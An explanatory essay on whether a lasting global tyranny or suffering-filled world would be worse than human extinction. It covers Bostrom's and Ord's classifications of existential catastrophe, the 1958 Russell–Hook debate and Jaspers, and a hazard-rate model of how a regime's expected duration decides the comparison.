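# Permanence and whether a totalitarian or suffering-filled world would be worse than extinction

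## What "worse than extinction" and "permanent" mean

Some possible futures might be worse than human extinction. The two standard examples are a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow and a world whose inhabitants mostly suffer. Many researchers who study existential risk, meaning threats to the whole of humanity's long-term future, think a tyranny or a world of suffering is worse than extinction only if it lasts and people cannot get out of it.

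The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a policy report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, says that a long future under an especially brutal worldwide totalitarian state "could arguably be worse than complete extinction". This claim depends on both the length and the brutality of that future. The journalist Minardi (2020) wrote about the idea for BBC readers in *The grim fate that could be 'worse than extinction'*, which starts with length, asking how much more permanent Nazi power could have become if Germany had beaten the United States to the atomic bomb.

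### The extinction baseline

Comparing a tyranny with extinction requires a common scale. One convention, the extinction baseline, gives human extinction a value of zero from the moment it happens, on the grounds that afterwards there is nobody for whom things could go well or badly. The value of any other outcome is the total of everything that happens from that same moment on, with good years adding to the total and bad years subtracting from it. An outcome is worse than extinction if its total is negative.

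Whether a terrible period is worse than extinction can depend on what follows it. If, for illustration, each year under a terrible regime counts as −1, each year of decent life as +1, and each year after extinction as 0, then a century of the regime followed by ten thousand decent years totals +9,900. The same century followed by extinction totals −100. Extinction at the outset would have been better only in the second case.

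The convention ignores how people die and what happens to animals, or to machines with feelings, once humans are gone. Zero on this scale is also far below the future most people hope for. A civilisation that stagnates when it could have flourished for a million years has lost almost everything it might have had, but it still scores above extinction if its people's lives are worth living on balance.

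### Totalitarian rule among the existential catastrophes

An autocracy is a government that concentrates power in very few hands. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classes about half the world's countries as autocracies. Totalitarian regimes are a much narrower group. According to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social impact, they differ in forcing the entire population into complete subservience to the state through mass violence, surveillance, intrusive policing and an official ideology. An ordinary autocrat wants to keep power and may leave alone people who do not threaten it, whereas a totalitarian regime seeks to control its subjects' whole lives, including what they believe.

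Stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or longer. No such regime has existed. Most totalitarian regimes have survived a few decades at most, and the economist Bryan Caplan, in *What the Future Holds*, asked whether they were short-lived by nature or by accident.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classed lasting tyranny with extinction as an existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defined such a risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". On that wording, intelligent machines that outlived humanity might count as survivors, a possibility the extinction baseline does not allow for. Bostrom separated global risks into endurable ones, where humanity can recover from the damage or find ways of coping, and terminal ones, where it cannot. He wrote that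 a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable for the species, because humanity could eventually recover. It could well be terminal for the peoples it persecuted.

Bostrom then sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. A bang is a fairly sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", his word for a civilisation with capacities far beyond those of present humans. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it covers only a very narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things that people value. Bostrom placed forms of tyranny in two of these classes. He listed a "repressive totalitarian global regime" as a shriek, and he counted as a crunch a misguided world government that halts progress and uses advanced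 surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt.

Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, distinguished three permanent outcomes in *The precipice* (2020): a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse) and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but in a terrible form, "with little or no value". He also divided dystopias by who wants them, as the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Dystopia* explains. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the arrangement and impose it on everyone else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the arrangement, but the inhabitants cannot coordinate to leave it. In a desired dystopia, most inhabitants are content with a world that has lost most of its value.

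An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed. A global tyranny could cause such suffering, but it could also happen without one, and the victims could be animals or digital minds as well as humans.

These classifications group lasting tyranny with extinction because both destroy most of what the future could have held, but they don't show that tyranny is worse. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys definitions based on extinction itself or on a loss of value, expected value or potential. All but the first measure a loss, so they can cover both a world with hardly any good in it and a world full of torment. Bostrom's repressive world government realises "a very small part" of the good things a posthuman world could contain, which is a small positive amount. He allows for a worse outcome in a related scenario,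 where a single uploaded human mind takes over the world and shapes it to its own selfish preferences. In the worst case, the result "would be worse than worthless".

### The argument in premises

Why should the ranking depend on duration at all? The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Extinction is irreversible. Nobody remains afterwards to start again, so its victims include, in a sense, every later generation that would have lived.
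2. A bad regime that falls, with people and the means of rebuilding still in place, leaves a future.
3. If that future is long and goes well, its value outweighs the harm that the regime did.
4. So a bad regime ranks below extinction only if it lasts long enough to use up most of the future, or if it forecloses recovery even after it ends.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made a famous, closely related argument, which the Global Priorities Project quotes. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. The Global Priorities Project adds that Parfit seems to assume the survivors would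 eventually rebuild civilisation without lasting damage, which may not be a safe assumption. The second premise above relies on the same assumption, but a regime could fall and leave people too few, too poor or too badly organised to recover.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which assumes that good lives later can make up for terrible lives earlier. Suffering-focused moral views, which give special priority to preventing suffering, often reject or limit this assumption. Someone who holds such a view cannot conclude that the regime is better than extinction just because it will end, no matter how good the following centuries are.

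### Three meanings of "permanent"

Writers use "permanent" and its near-synonyms for at least three different things, and the argument treats them differently.

The loosest meaning of "permanent" is "very long". Caplan, writing at Econlib (2008), gave a 5% probability to a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an earlier profile of the problem, restated this as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" and then judged the risk much lower, because most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be perpetual. That is a fair point about perpetual regimes, but Caplan's estimate covered any that lasted a thousand years. The organisation's later article quotes his wording correctly, though it still applies "stable totalitarianism" to anything from centuries to perpetuity.

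The slip matters a good deal for the comparison with extinction. The Global Priorities Project describes a human future that could last a million years or more. A thousand-year tyranny would take up 0.1% of a million-year future. About forty generations would live and die under it, which is a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but if humanity then recovered, 999,000 years would remain. Under the third premise, that regime is probably much better than extinction.

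In the strict sense, "permanent" means lasting for all or nearly all of the time civilisation could otherwise have had. Because this is a share of the available time, no particular number of years guarantees it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest that life could survive for millions of years on Earth and plausibly for trillions in space. A regime that lasted a million years might therefore span the whole future of a civilisation that stayed on Earth, but only about a millionth of the future of one that spread into space.

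Their subject is lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change. There must be real uncertainty about that feature beforehand, and the event must leave a much smaller set of likely possibilities. Examples include extinction and a moment after which everyone powerful holds values from some narrow set and nobody powerful is ever likely to adopt others. They call this kind of value lock-in permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends, but they also count cases that end sooner, provided they last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the future is. One of their examples ends after a billion years, when the civilisation meets aliens. Lock-in need not be bad, since people might want to lock in some basic human rights.

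Ord had described lock-in differently, as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it raises the question of who has the ability to make the change. Suppose a regime hands its army and police to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and that the AI's designers have built it to dislike reform. The AI would be able to change the regime's policy but would never do so. It is hard to say whether change is "impossible" in that case, but we can still predict that it will not happen.

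The last meaning of "permanent" is that there is no way back, which can be true of a state of affairs that doesn't last long. "Inescapability" is a better word for this. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, with no chance of escape. After some thousands of years, a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and the last humans die. The regime was brief compared with a possible million years, but nothing good ever followed it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that the worst of the damage came when the regime locked itself in, since something was then bound to wipe out humanity eventually. Compared with extinction at the time of the takeover, the only difference is the years under the regime. If those years were bad on balance, the earlier extinction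 would have been better.

Ord takes a similar view in a passage that 80,000 Hours reproduces. He writes that a bad period is an existential catastrophe if, once it ends, humanity is much more likely to fall into extinction or collapse than to fulfil its potential. The period need not last millions of years or be impossible to escape. If all the chances of success are still open at the end, he calls it a dark age.

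Inescapability also comes in degrees. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's second example is a global totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems wrong to deny that this is a permanent loss, since people have every reason to avoid such a regime, but calling it permanent becomes very odd if humanity later escapes and recovers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the average worth of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Entering the regime is then one catastrophe, and losing the remaining hope of escape would be a second. Escaping would be a large gain in expected value, which they call a "eucatastrophe", borrowing Tolkien's word.

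A permanent, inescapable regime is worse than extinction only if the lives in it are bad enough. Duration multiplies the value of each year, so it cannot make a positive total negative. The EA Forum entry gives the example of a world where everyone lives for ever like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. Under classical utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total happiness minus total suffering, this world would be far better than extinction, but it might still count as a dystopia because a world optimised for good experiences would be enormously better. Another of the entry's examples, from Bostrom, is a busy, highly advanced society of machines in which nobody is conscious. If wellbeing requires consciousness, that society has zero value, the same as extinction, however long it lasts.

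A world falls below the baseline only if its lives are, taken together, worse than no lives, and it is debatable whether lives under even a harsh tyranny are that bad. A stronger candidate than most is a toy example by the blogger Scott Alexander, which the same entry uses to illustrate undesired dystopias. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who breaks the rules. The system continues even though every citizen hates it.

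## The Cold War argument that tyranny ends and extinction does not

In 1958 the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued in print about whether Soviet rule over the whole world would be worse than human extinction. Russell, who was campaigning against nuclear weapons, thought extinction was worse because people living under tyranny still have a future. Hook, a former Marxist who had become a prominent American anti-communist, took the other side.

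Hook and Russell debated in The New Leader, an American anti-communist magazine. Hook began on 7 April with "Foreign Policy for Survival", which the magazine sent to Russell three days later, according to BRACERS (2004), McMaster University's catalogue of Russell's correspondence. Russell's reply appeared on 26 May, in the same issue as Hook's answer, "A Freeman's Choice". BRACERS lists a second exchange in July, with Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats". In a handwritten note from the 1960s, transcribed in BRACERS, Russell recalled the question as whether "the extermination of mankind would be better or worse than a communist victory".

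The slogan "better red than dead", which people often used to sum up Russell's side of such arguments, does not fit his views well, and the anti-communists' reversal of it does not fit Hook's well either. Russell's book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* nowhere advocates surrender to the Soviet Union, as The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* pointed out in 1962. Hook thought it absurd to suppose that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender, and he warned that if the West disarmed, it might end up "both Red and Dead".

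### Russell's case: nobody knows the future

In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell wrote that Hook thought Soviet world rule would be so dreadful that human extinction would be better. Russell replied that we do not know the future, which may be immensely better than the past as long as people survive. He gave the example of the Mongol Empire, writing that the times of Genghis Khan were horrible but those of Kublai Khan, only a generation later, were admirable.

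Genghis died in 1227, and his grandson Kublai took power in 1260. Nobody had overthrown the dynasty in between, so the example suggests that a cruel regime can soften under a ruler who inherits it, without a revolt or foreign rescue. It is a weak example in other ways, because the Mongols never ruled the whole world and "admirable" is generous to a ruler who finished the conquest of China by force. Russell (1961) himself noted in *Has Man a Future?* that the Mongols did "irreparable damage" in Persia, which shows that a regime can become milder towards its later subjects and still leave permanent harm.

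Russell admitted that Hook could have produced plenty of contrary examples, and that history therefore couldn't decide the matter. He appealed instead to hope, arguing that survival was preferable because any chance of a better world depended on it. He conceded that this was not a logical argument, but expected most people to find it convincing. A single case of a tyranny softening rapidly does refute the claim that such change cannot happen, but it doesn't show how likely the change is.

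In *Has Man a Future?* Russell argued more generally that there had been many dreadful tyrannies, but people had in time reformed them or swept them away. Even if communism was as bad as its worst enemies believed, he argued, later generations could improve it. The same was true of the West, even if it was as bad as the most extreme Stalinists believed, so a communist had no better reason than Hook to prefer extinction to defeat.

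The book also shows how heavily Russell's case for survival relied on the future. He imagines the last man pleading for his species before Osiris, the Egyptian judge of the dead. Russell wishes the man could say that human life has generally been happy, but he thinks most people since the invention of agriculture have lived with hardship and excessive toil. He considers the species worth preserving for what it might yet achieve. If a regime could permanently prevent those achievements, Russell would have had little left to say in defense of survival.

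Russell had already described how a regime might do that in *The Impact of Science on Society*, a book from the early 1950s. He argued that modern technique gives a dictatorship more power than any earlier one could have had. In his account, the state runs every school and can close children's minds to whatever contradicts the official creed. It also owns the paper supply, the broadcasting stations and the cinemas. Dissenters can only whisper to one another, and better methods of spying have made even that very dangerous. A conspiracy brought down the Roman emperor Nero, but Russell thought he might have died of old age if he had had the Soviet secret police to protect him. When Russell appealed to the fate of past tyrannies in 1961, he did not answer this objection, which is serious because most of those tyrannies had no such tools.

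### Hook's case: resistance would fail

Russell was Hook's opponent, and his summary omits much of what Hook believed. In *The Cold War and the West*, a contribution to a *Partisan Review* symposium, Hook (1962) wrote that there would be no nuclear war if the free world was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He said he had given his reasons at length in the debates with Russell. He thought the balance of terror could hold until both sides agreed to disarm under inspection. If war came anyway, he thought it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that it would destroy all life. He was asking the West to run a risk he considered small, rather than to choose extinction.

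Russell thought the risk was large. He wrote that American radar operators had mistaken flights of birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and that bombers had set off before anyone caught the error. He thought a fatal mistake was not very likely in any given month but almost certain over a long cold war.

Hook also argued that surrender would not make the West safe. The Chinese communists might well turn on the Soviet Union once they had their own nuclear weapons, and the disarmed West could then die in a war between its conquerors.

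Hook gave three reasons to expect that resistance would fail if the West surrendered. First, European resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free, or at least hostile to him. Second, communist dictatorships organised fake underground movements to help them destroy the real ones. Third, a communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its entire resistance movement or face immediate destruction.

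Hook imagined people being told, after the ultimatum, that the underground fighters are saints and heroes but will die anyway if the rockets fly, so they should give themselves up and save the women and children. The same reasoning had supported disarmament. If survival outweighs freedom on the day of surrender, it presumably outweighs freedom on every later day, so fear of extinction could keep the tyranny in place without the regime ever having to fire a rocket.

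Hook's argument has two gaps. First, his three reasons all concern an organised underground. They don't rule out a milder successor, a split among the rulers or a loss of faith in the official creed, and Russell's Mongol example involved no resistance at all. Second, Hook's remarks about China are hard to reconcile with his picture of a single government that holds every nuclear weapon. If the communist powers turned against each other, there would again be states hostile to Moscow, which by his own account had been enough to sustain resistance against Hitler. He can still say that such a split would make nuclear war more likely, but if the danger is that the tyranny ends in a war nobody survives, he has given up the claim that it would last for ever.

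### How long, and whether life without freedom is worth having

Russell and Hook disagreed about how long a communist world would last and about the worth of the lives in it. Historical evidence about the fall of regimes bears only on the first question.

Hook thought the Cold War was about the freedom to choose one's own way of life, to be different, and to say "no" to tyranny. He pointed out that Britain had given Russell, its severest critic, the Order of Merit, while not one Soviet writer had dared to defend the novelist Boris Pasternak in public. He described the defendants in Stalin's show trials as "brain-washed creatures who once were men". On that view, many people would be alive in a long communist future, but few would live fully human lives. Hook also valued freedom because it let people correct injustices. He admitted that Western countries had many, but argued that their citizens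 could remove them as long as governments still depended on freely given consent.

Russell thought Hook's side exaggerated the contrast. He wrote that Spain under the dictator Franco had nearly as little liberty as Russia under Khrushchev, and that Western governments befriended Spain in every possible way. Few people would have said Spaniards were better off dead.

Someone could accept everything Hook said about freedom and still agree with Russell's ranking. If a life without freedom is worth nothing, tyranny is only as bad as extinction, and even a small chance of regaining freedom makes survival the better outcome. To reject the ranking, Hook would have to argue that life without freedom is worse than nothing, which is a stronger claim than "not worth having", though the two are easy to confuse in a slogan.

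### Jaspers on total rule and the bomb

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers gave a radio talk on the atomic bomb in 1956, published it as a pamphlet in 1957 and followed it with a long book in 1958, according to *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility* (Andrén, 2019). In the book, titled *The Future of Mankind* in English, he described the bomb and totalitarian rule as the two great dangers of the age. Time's review, *Books* (1961), quoted his comparison: "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living."

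According to *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024), Jaspers gave equal weight to the dangers of nuclear war and total rule, and refused to accept total rule to avoid nuclear war. He believed that people are most fully human when they are willing to risk their lives for something beyond survival. He thought life without freedom was not even the life of an animal in nature, and called it "an artificial horror".

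He had considered whether a tyranny would end much earlier, and from experience. The Nazis had marked him and his wife for a concentration camp in 1945, and the American army saved them by capturing Heidelberg. That year, in a passage that Printculture's *Spoken in 1945* reproduces from *The Question of German Guilt*, he warned that a dictatorship in America would differ from Germany's, which outsiders could end. He thought that people could not free themselves from within once a dictatorship was in place, and that if the English-speaking countries fell, no one outside would be left to free them. Hook made the same point seventeen years later.

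Jaspers did not think that such a regime would be strictly permanent. He said that man cannot be enslaved for ever, but called this a very distant comfort, like Plato's remark that in infinite time everything possible will happen somewhere. He is a little more hopeful in *The Future of Mankind*, where he writes that if one bomb fell, the others might not all follow and some people might survive, and that if fear of the bomb drove humanity into totalitarian slavery, people might still find their way back to freedom.

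That second uncertainty makes Jaspers's equal weighting hard to defend as a ranking of outcomes, unless life under total rule is bad enough to offset the chance of recovery. But he was asking what people may agree to in order to stay alive, and does not appear to have been adding up good and bad years. Someone can reject a bargain as degrading without believing it leads to the worse result.

Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, praised the book highly but objected to his appeal to sacrifice. As Bousquet explains, Morgenthau argued that people who die for a cause give their deaths meaning through those who live on and remember, and that a nuclear war that leaves no posterity takes that meaning away. *Quick and the Dead*, a 1958 article in the magazine Worldview, similarly argued that a man may choose death for himself, but only for the sake of life for others, so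 nobody can rightly take part in the suicide of the human race.

Russell made the point through Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary famous for demanding liberty or death. Henry's death might have helped bring liberty to others, but a nuclear war could not. Russell thought such a war might end the species or leave scattered bands of plunderers, and that survivors could at best expect tight despotisms that rationed every necessity. He also said that millions of people in India and Africa wanted no part in the quarrel, and asked what right anyone had to kill them out of dislike for communism. Hook could answer that deterrence was meant to save those people too, but that answer depends on deterrence working.

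### What the end of Soviet rule does and does not settle

Russell died in 1970 and Hook in 1989, so neither saw the Soviet Union dissolve in December 1991. Communist rule in Russia had lasted 74 years and ended without a nuclear war, 33 years after their exchange. Many people who had lived under Stalin were still alive.

This favours Russell on the question of duration. The regime had also softened long before it fell. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors ended the mass terror and released most of the labour camp prisoners, which illustrates Russell's point better than the two Khans do. In 1962 Hook dismissed the argument that Khrushchev was milder than Stalin. He said the people who used it would have refused to fight Stalin too, so it could not be their real reason. He may have been right about their motives, but the softening was still evidence that such a regime could change.

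The first gap in Hook's argument is that Soviet rule could end even if he was right that organised resistance was hopeless. No underground army defeated the state. Mikhail Gorbachev, the head of the Communist Party, relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections. The leaders of the Soviet republics pulled away from Moscow, and in August 1991 a group of hardliners tried to seize power and failed. Recovery was uneven, though. The Baltic states became stable democracies, while Turkmenistan passed from one dictatorship to another.

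The events of 1991 also give Hook some support, because the West had neither surrendered nor fought a nuclear war, as he had said was possible. How much credit his judgement deserves depends on how likely war had been, and one peaceful outcome is weak evidence of that. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would have had about a 72% chance of avoiding it over the 33 years to 1991. At 5% a year, the chance would have been about 18%, so survival would have been unlikely but not extraordinary. Survival is therefore stronger evidence against Russell's talk of near-certainty than against his fear of nuclear war.

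This does not settle the two men's argument, which was about a regime that rules the whole world. The Soviet Union had to keep up with richer military rivals. Its citizens could compare their lives with those of people in the West, and its government spent vast sums jamming foreign radio broadcasts, as Hook noted at the time. Dissidents could go abroad and be published there. Historians disagree about how much each of these pressures contributed to the collapse, but a world government would face none of them. The Soviet record, though good evidence about regimes with rivals, is therefore much weaker evidence about a world government.

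Still, a regime without rivals would not necessarily last longer. In *The Impact of Science on Society*, Russell observed that members of any organisation built for conflict are reluctant to criticise their leaders and tolerate abuses of power that they would otherwise bitterly resent. Governments therefore have a reason to encourage a war mentality. A regime that had conquered everyone would no longer face the foreign pressure that helped weaken the Soviet Union, but it would also have no foreign enemy to help justify its rule.

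## How expected duration enters the comparison

Russell and Hook argued about how long a communist world would last, but neither said how long it would have to last to be worse than extinction. That depends on how bad each year of the regime is, how good life would be after it, and how many good years people could then expect. A small model combines these factors, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured any of them for a world regime.

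### A threshold for duration

Suppose a regime rules the whole world and each year under it has a value of −s, where extinction has a value of zero. Each year the regime lasts, it has a chance h of falling, called its hazard rate. If it falls, there is a chance r that people recover and live in a civilisation worth v per year. If they don't recover, nothing of value follows. Something unrelated to the regime, such as an asteroid or a pandemic, ends civilisation at a rate of d per year.

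Left to itself, such a regime lasts 1/h years on average, or 50 years if the hazard rate is 2% a year. At that rate, half of such regimes would end within about 35 years, and roughly one in seven would last more than a century. As Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect*, a constant hazard rate is also "memoryless", meaning that the time something has already lasted makes no difference to how much time it has left.

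Because civilisation might end before the regime does, people can expect to spend slightly less than 1/h years under it. The exact figure is 1/(h + d) years, at a total cost of s/(h + d). The chance that the regime falls before civilisation ends is h/(h + d), since the two events compete in proportion to their rates. If people then recover, they can expect 1/d good years, worth v/d. Adding the good and bad parts gives:

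total value = (h × rv/d − s) ÷ (h + d)

The divisor is always positive, so the total is negative exactly when s is larger than h × rv/d. Dividing both sides by s and h turns this into a condition on the regime's expected duration. The regime is worse than extinction exactly when:

1/h > rv/(sd)

Each additional year under the regime does harm s and brings a chance h of an outcome worth rv/d. If s is greater than h times rv/d, every year has negative expected value, and extinction at the outset would have been better.

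Suppose a bad year is as bad as a good year is good (s = v) and recovery is certain (r = 1). If civilisation faces a 0.1% chance of ending each year (d = 0.001), the threshold is 1,000 years. If the chance is one in a million (d = 0.000001), the threshold is a million years. But if a year under the regime is a thousand times as bad as a good year is good (s = 1,000v), the second threshold falls to 1,000 years.

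At the threshold, the expected number of bad years multiplied by s equals the expected number of good years multiplied by v. The regime therefore has to take up half of the expected years if s = v, but only about a thousandth of them if s = 1,000v. It has to take up most of them only if a bad year is less bad than a good year is good. A ratio of 1,000 would require something extreme, such as intense and universal suffering, a population far larger than a free world would have, or digital minds that run so fast that each calendar year holds many years of experience.

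If recovery is impossible (r = 0), the threshold is zero and even a short regime is worse than extinction, as in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of a regime that nobody can escape before a supervolcano kills everyone. Otherwise, the threshold is proportional to the chance of recovery. With s = v and d = 0.000001, lowering that chance from 100% to 1% cuts the threshold from a million years to 10,000. If life under the regime is worth living on balance, s is negative and no duration is long enough to make it worse than extinction. The same is true if such a life is worth exactly nothing and there is any chance of recovery.

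A world regime might make extinction less likely while it lasts, for example by banning dangerous research, but this would not move the threshold. A lower risk of extinction increases both the time people can expect to spend under the regime and the chance that they live to see it fall, in the same proportion. This widens the gap in value between accepting the regime and going extinct, but it doesn't change which is better. The risk of extinction after the regime falls does affect the ranking.

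### How background risk limits the value of recovery

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad examined how much the later risk of extinction matters, though he was writing about a different question. He starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, the expected value of the whole future is only four times the value of one century. If it is 0.1%, the whole future is worth nearly a thousand times as much as one century.

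Thorstad argued against the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable because the future could be so long. Its supporters often also think the current risk is very high. He pointed out that the second belief undermines the first, since the future is likely to be short if a high risk persists. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) gives an example from Bostrom in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, for a total of ten million billion lives. With a 20% risk of extinction per century, the expected number drops to about four billion.

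By the same arithmetic, extinction risk shortens the future that people could expect after a tyranny. With s = v and certain recovery, a regime would be worse than extinction if it were expected to last more than about four centuries at the 20% risk, or about a thousand centuries at the 0.1% risk. Someone who thinks extinction is likely should therefore be more willing to rank a tyranny below extinction, because they should expect a shorter good future after the tyranny ends.

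Published risk estimates come close to both illustrative values of d. According to Thorstad, Ord put the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at one in 10,000, or about one in a million per year. Ord's estimate for all causes this century was one in six, or about 0.18% per year. If that annual risk continued for ever, civilisation could expect to last roughly 550 more years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, discusses the economist Nicholas Stern's estimate of 0.1% per year. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought that estimate was at least ten times too high.

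Most people who give high estimates of the risk think humanity is passing through a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it survives. In a version of Thorstad's model that includes this drop, a 20% risk per century that lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1% makes the future worth about 640 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the future is worth about four, as if the risk had never dropped. A later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, compares this to a person with a 20% daily chance of dying, who has a good chance of a long life if the danger lasts a weekend but almost none if it lasts a year.

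Thorstad doubts that the risk will drop so far and so soon. For instance, he argues that settling other planets would protect people mainly from natural disasters, which Ord estimates make up a tiny part of the total risk. He sets aside the suggestion, which he credits to Bostrom, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. If that entity were the tyrant, the lower risk would not improve the world's ranking against extinction unless the risk stayed low after the tyrant fell.

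The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a related result in *The Paradox of Doom*. In their model, a family line of constant size that cares equally about all its generations still discounts the future, at a rate equal to the yearly risk of extinction. Having children can make up for individual deaths, but not for extinction. People who recognise a high risk of extinction therefore have less reason to invest in preventing it, which is the paradox in the title. By the same logic, they have less reason to endure a tyranny for the sake of what might follow.

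Growth could change these results a great deal. If the value of a recovered civilisation grows by a fixed percentage each year, and that percentage is at least as large as the risk of extinction, its expected value has no limit. At a risk of one in a million, growth of one part in a million a year would be enough if it never stopped. Growiec and Prettner have to rule out such growth to keep their totals finite. Slower kinds of growth matter too. In Thorstad's model, a future whose value grows with the square of time is worth 180 centuries at the 20% risk, compared with four if its value stays constant. But a regime might also expand, and s would then grow as its victims multiplied, so growth does not clearly favour either side.

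Thorstad's results alone can't settle the ranking because he models every existential catastrophe as extinction. One of his reasons is that, on many views, whatever happens after other kinds of catastrophe has comparatively little value. That is reasonable for a stagnant society whose people live tolerable lives, but not for a regime with a large s, where what happens afterwards could matter more than anything else in the calculation.

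The basic model also assumes that a recovered civilisation never falls under another tyranny. If it instead relapses into the same kind of regime at a rate of k per year, the threshold becomes rv/(s(d + k)), so relapse has the same effect as extra background risk. A regime at the threshold is worth the same as extinction, so relapsing into it loses as much value as dying out. With s = v, certain recovery and d = 0.000001, a relapse rate of 0.1% per year lowers the threshold from a million years to about 1,000.

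The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives some reason to take relapse seriously. He models attempts to improve the far future and discounts their value to account for later events that would cancel the difference they make. He suggests that people can undo changes to institutions and values fairly easily, or bring them about later if a first attempt fails, whereas preventing extinction makes a more lasting difference. This supports Russell's side by suggesting that a tyranny is easier to reverse than extinction, but it also weakens that side because a free society after the tyranny would be reversible too.

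### Splitting the hazard rate by cause

A regime can end in several ways, and its hazard rate is the sum of the rates for each. Suppose the death of leaders, foreign rivals, revolt and a change of values would each end the regime at a rate of 0.5% per year. The total rate is then 2% per year, so the expected duration is 50 years.

Removing one cause raises the expected duration to 67 years, and removing two raises it to 100. Removing three raises it only to 200 years, which would be terrible for the people living then but is far short of even the 1,000-year threshold. The remaining cause would have to become five times weaker for the expected duration to reach 1,000 years, and 5,000 times weaker for it to reach a million.

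It is therefore not enough to show that a new technology would eliminate most of the ways in which tyrannies have ended, because the duration depends mainly on the ways that remain. But each removal adds more time than the one before: 17 years, then 33, then 100. A regime that has already dealt with three causes gains an enormous amount from dealing with the fourth, and its opponents lose as much.

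Thorstad splits extinction risk in the same way, into a biological part and everything else, and considers a $250 billion programme that would cut the biological part by 1%. An earlier analysis had put the cost at between about 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved, using the highest of its three estimates of how often biological catastrophes would happen. When Thorstad added a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200, because many of the people the programme saved from a pandemic would still have died in another catastrophe.

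The causes may affect one another, so an analysis that takes them one by one could get the total rate wrong in either direction. Foreign rivals can arm rebels, and a leader's death can give plotters an opportunity. If half of the 0.5% rate for revolt depended on foreign help, then removing foreign rivals would lower the total by 0.75 percentage points, and the regime could expect to last 80 years instead of 67. Suppressing one cause might also strengthen another, for example if a ban on peaceful opposition drove more people to revolt.

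Even a very low hazard rate adds up to a large risk over a very long period. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each century would have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but less than a 1 in 10^42 chance of lasting a million years. Thorstad makes the same point about human survival. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction would have to be below about two in a million per century. Claiming that a regime would last for millions of years therefore means claiming that its risk of falling is extremely low every year.

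### Small chances of near-permanence

So far the hazard rate has been a known number. In practice people would have to guess it, and a small chance that the regime is extremely durable can affect the comparison more than everything else they believe about the regime.

Suppose a regime has a 99% chance of being an ordinary kind with an expected lifespan of 50 years, and a 1% chance of being a durable kind with an expected lifespan of a million years. The ordinary kind contributes 49.5 years to the average and the durable kind contributes 10,000, so the expected duration is about 10,050 years, almost all of it from the unlikely case.

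The expected duration is the average of the durations under each hazard rate, so the lowest rates contribute most to it. Averaging the rates instead would hide this. The average rate is 1.98%, which seems to imply a duration of about 50 years. The same holds for background risk, as *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out about Stern's and Ng's estimates. If yearly risks of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the expected future is 5,500 years, the same as with a known risk of about 0.018%, which is much closer to the lower estimate.

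Whether the 1% chance decides the ranking depends on s. Take a background risk of one in a million per year and certain recovery, and measure everything in good years. With s = 1,000v:

- The ordinary regime is worth about +950,000. It costs the equivalent of 50,000 good years, but nearly a million good years follow.
- The durable regime is worth about −500 million. Civilisation has an even chance of ending before the regime does, so people can expect half a million years under it.

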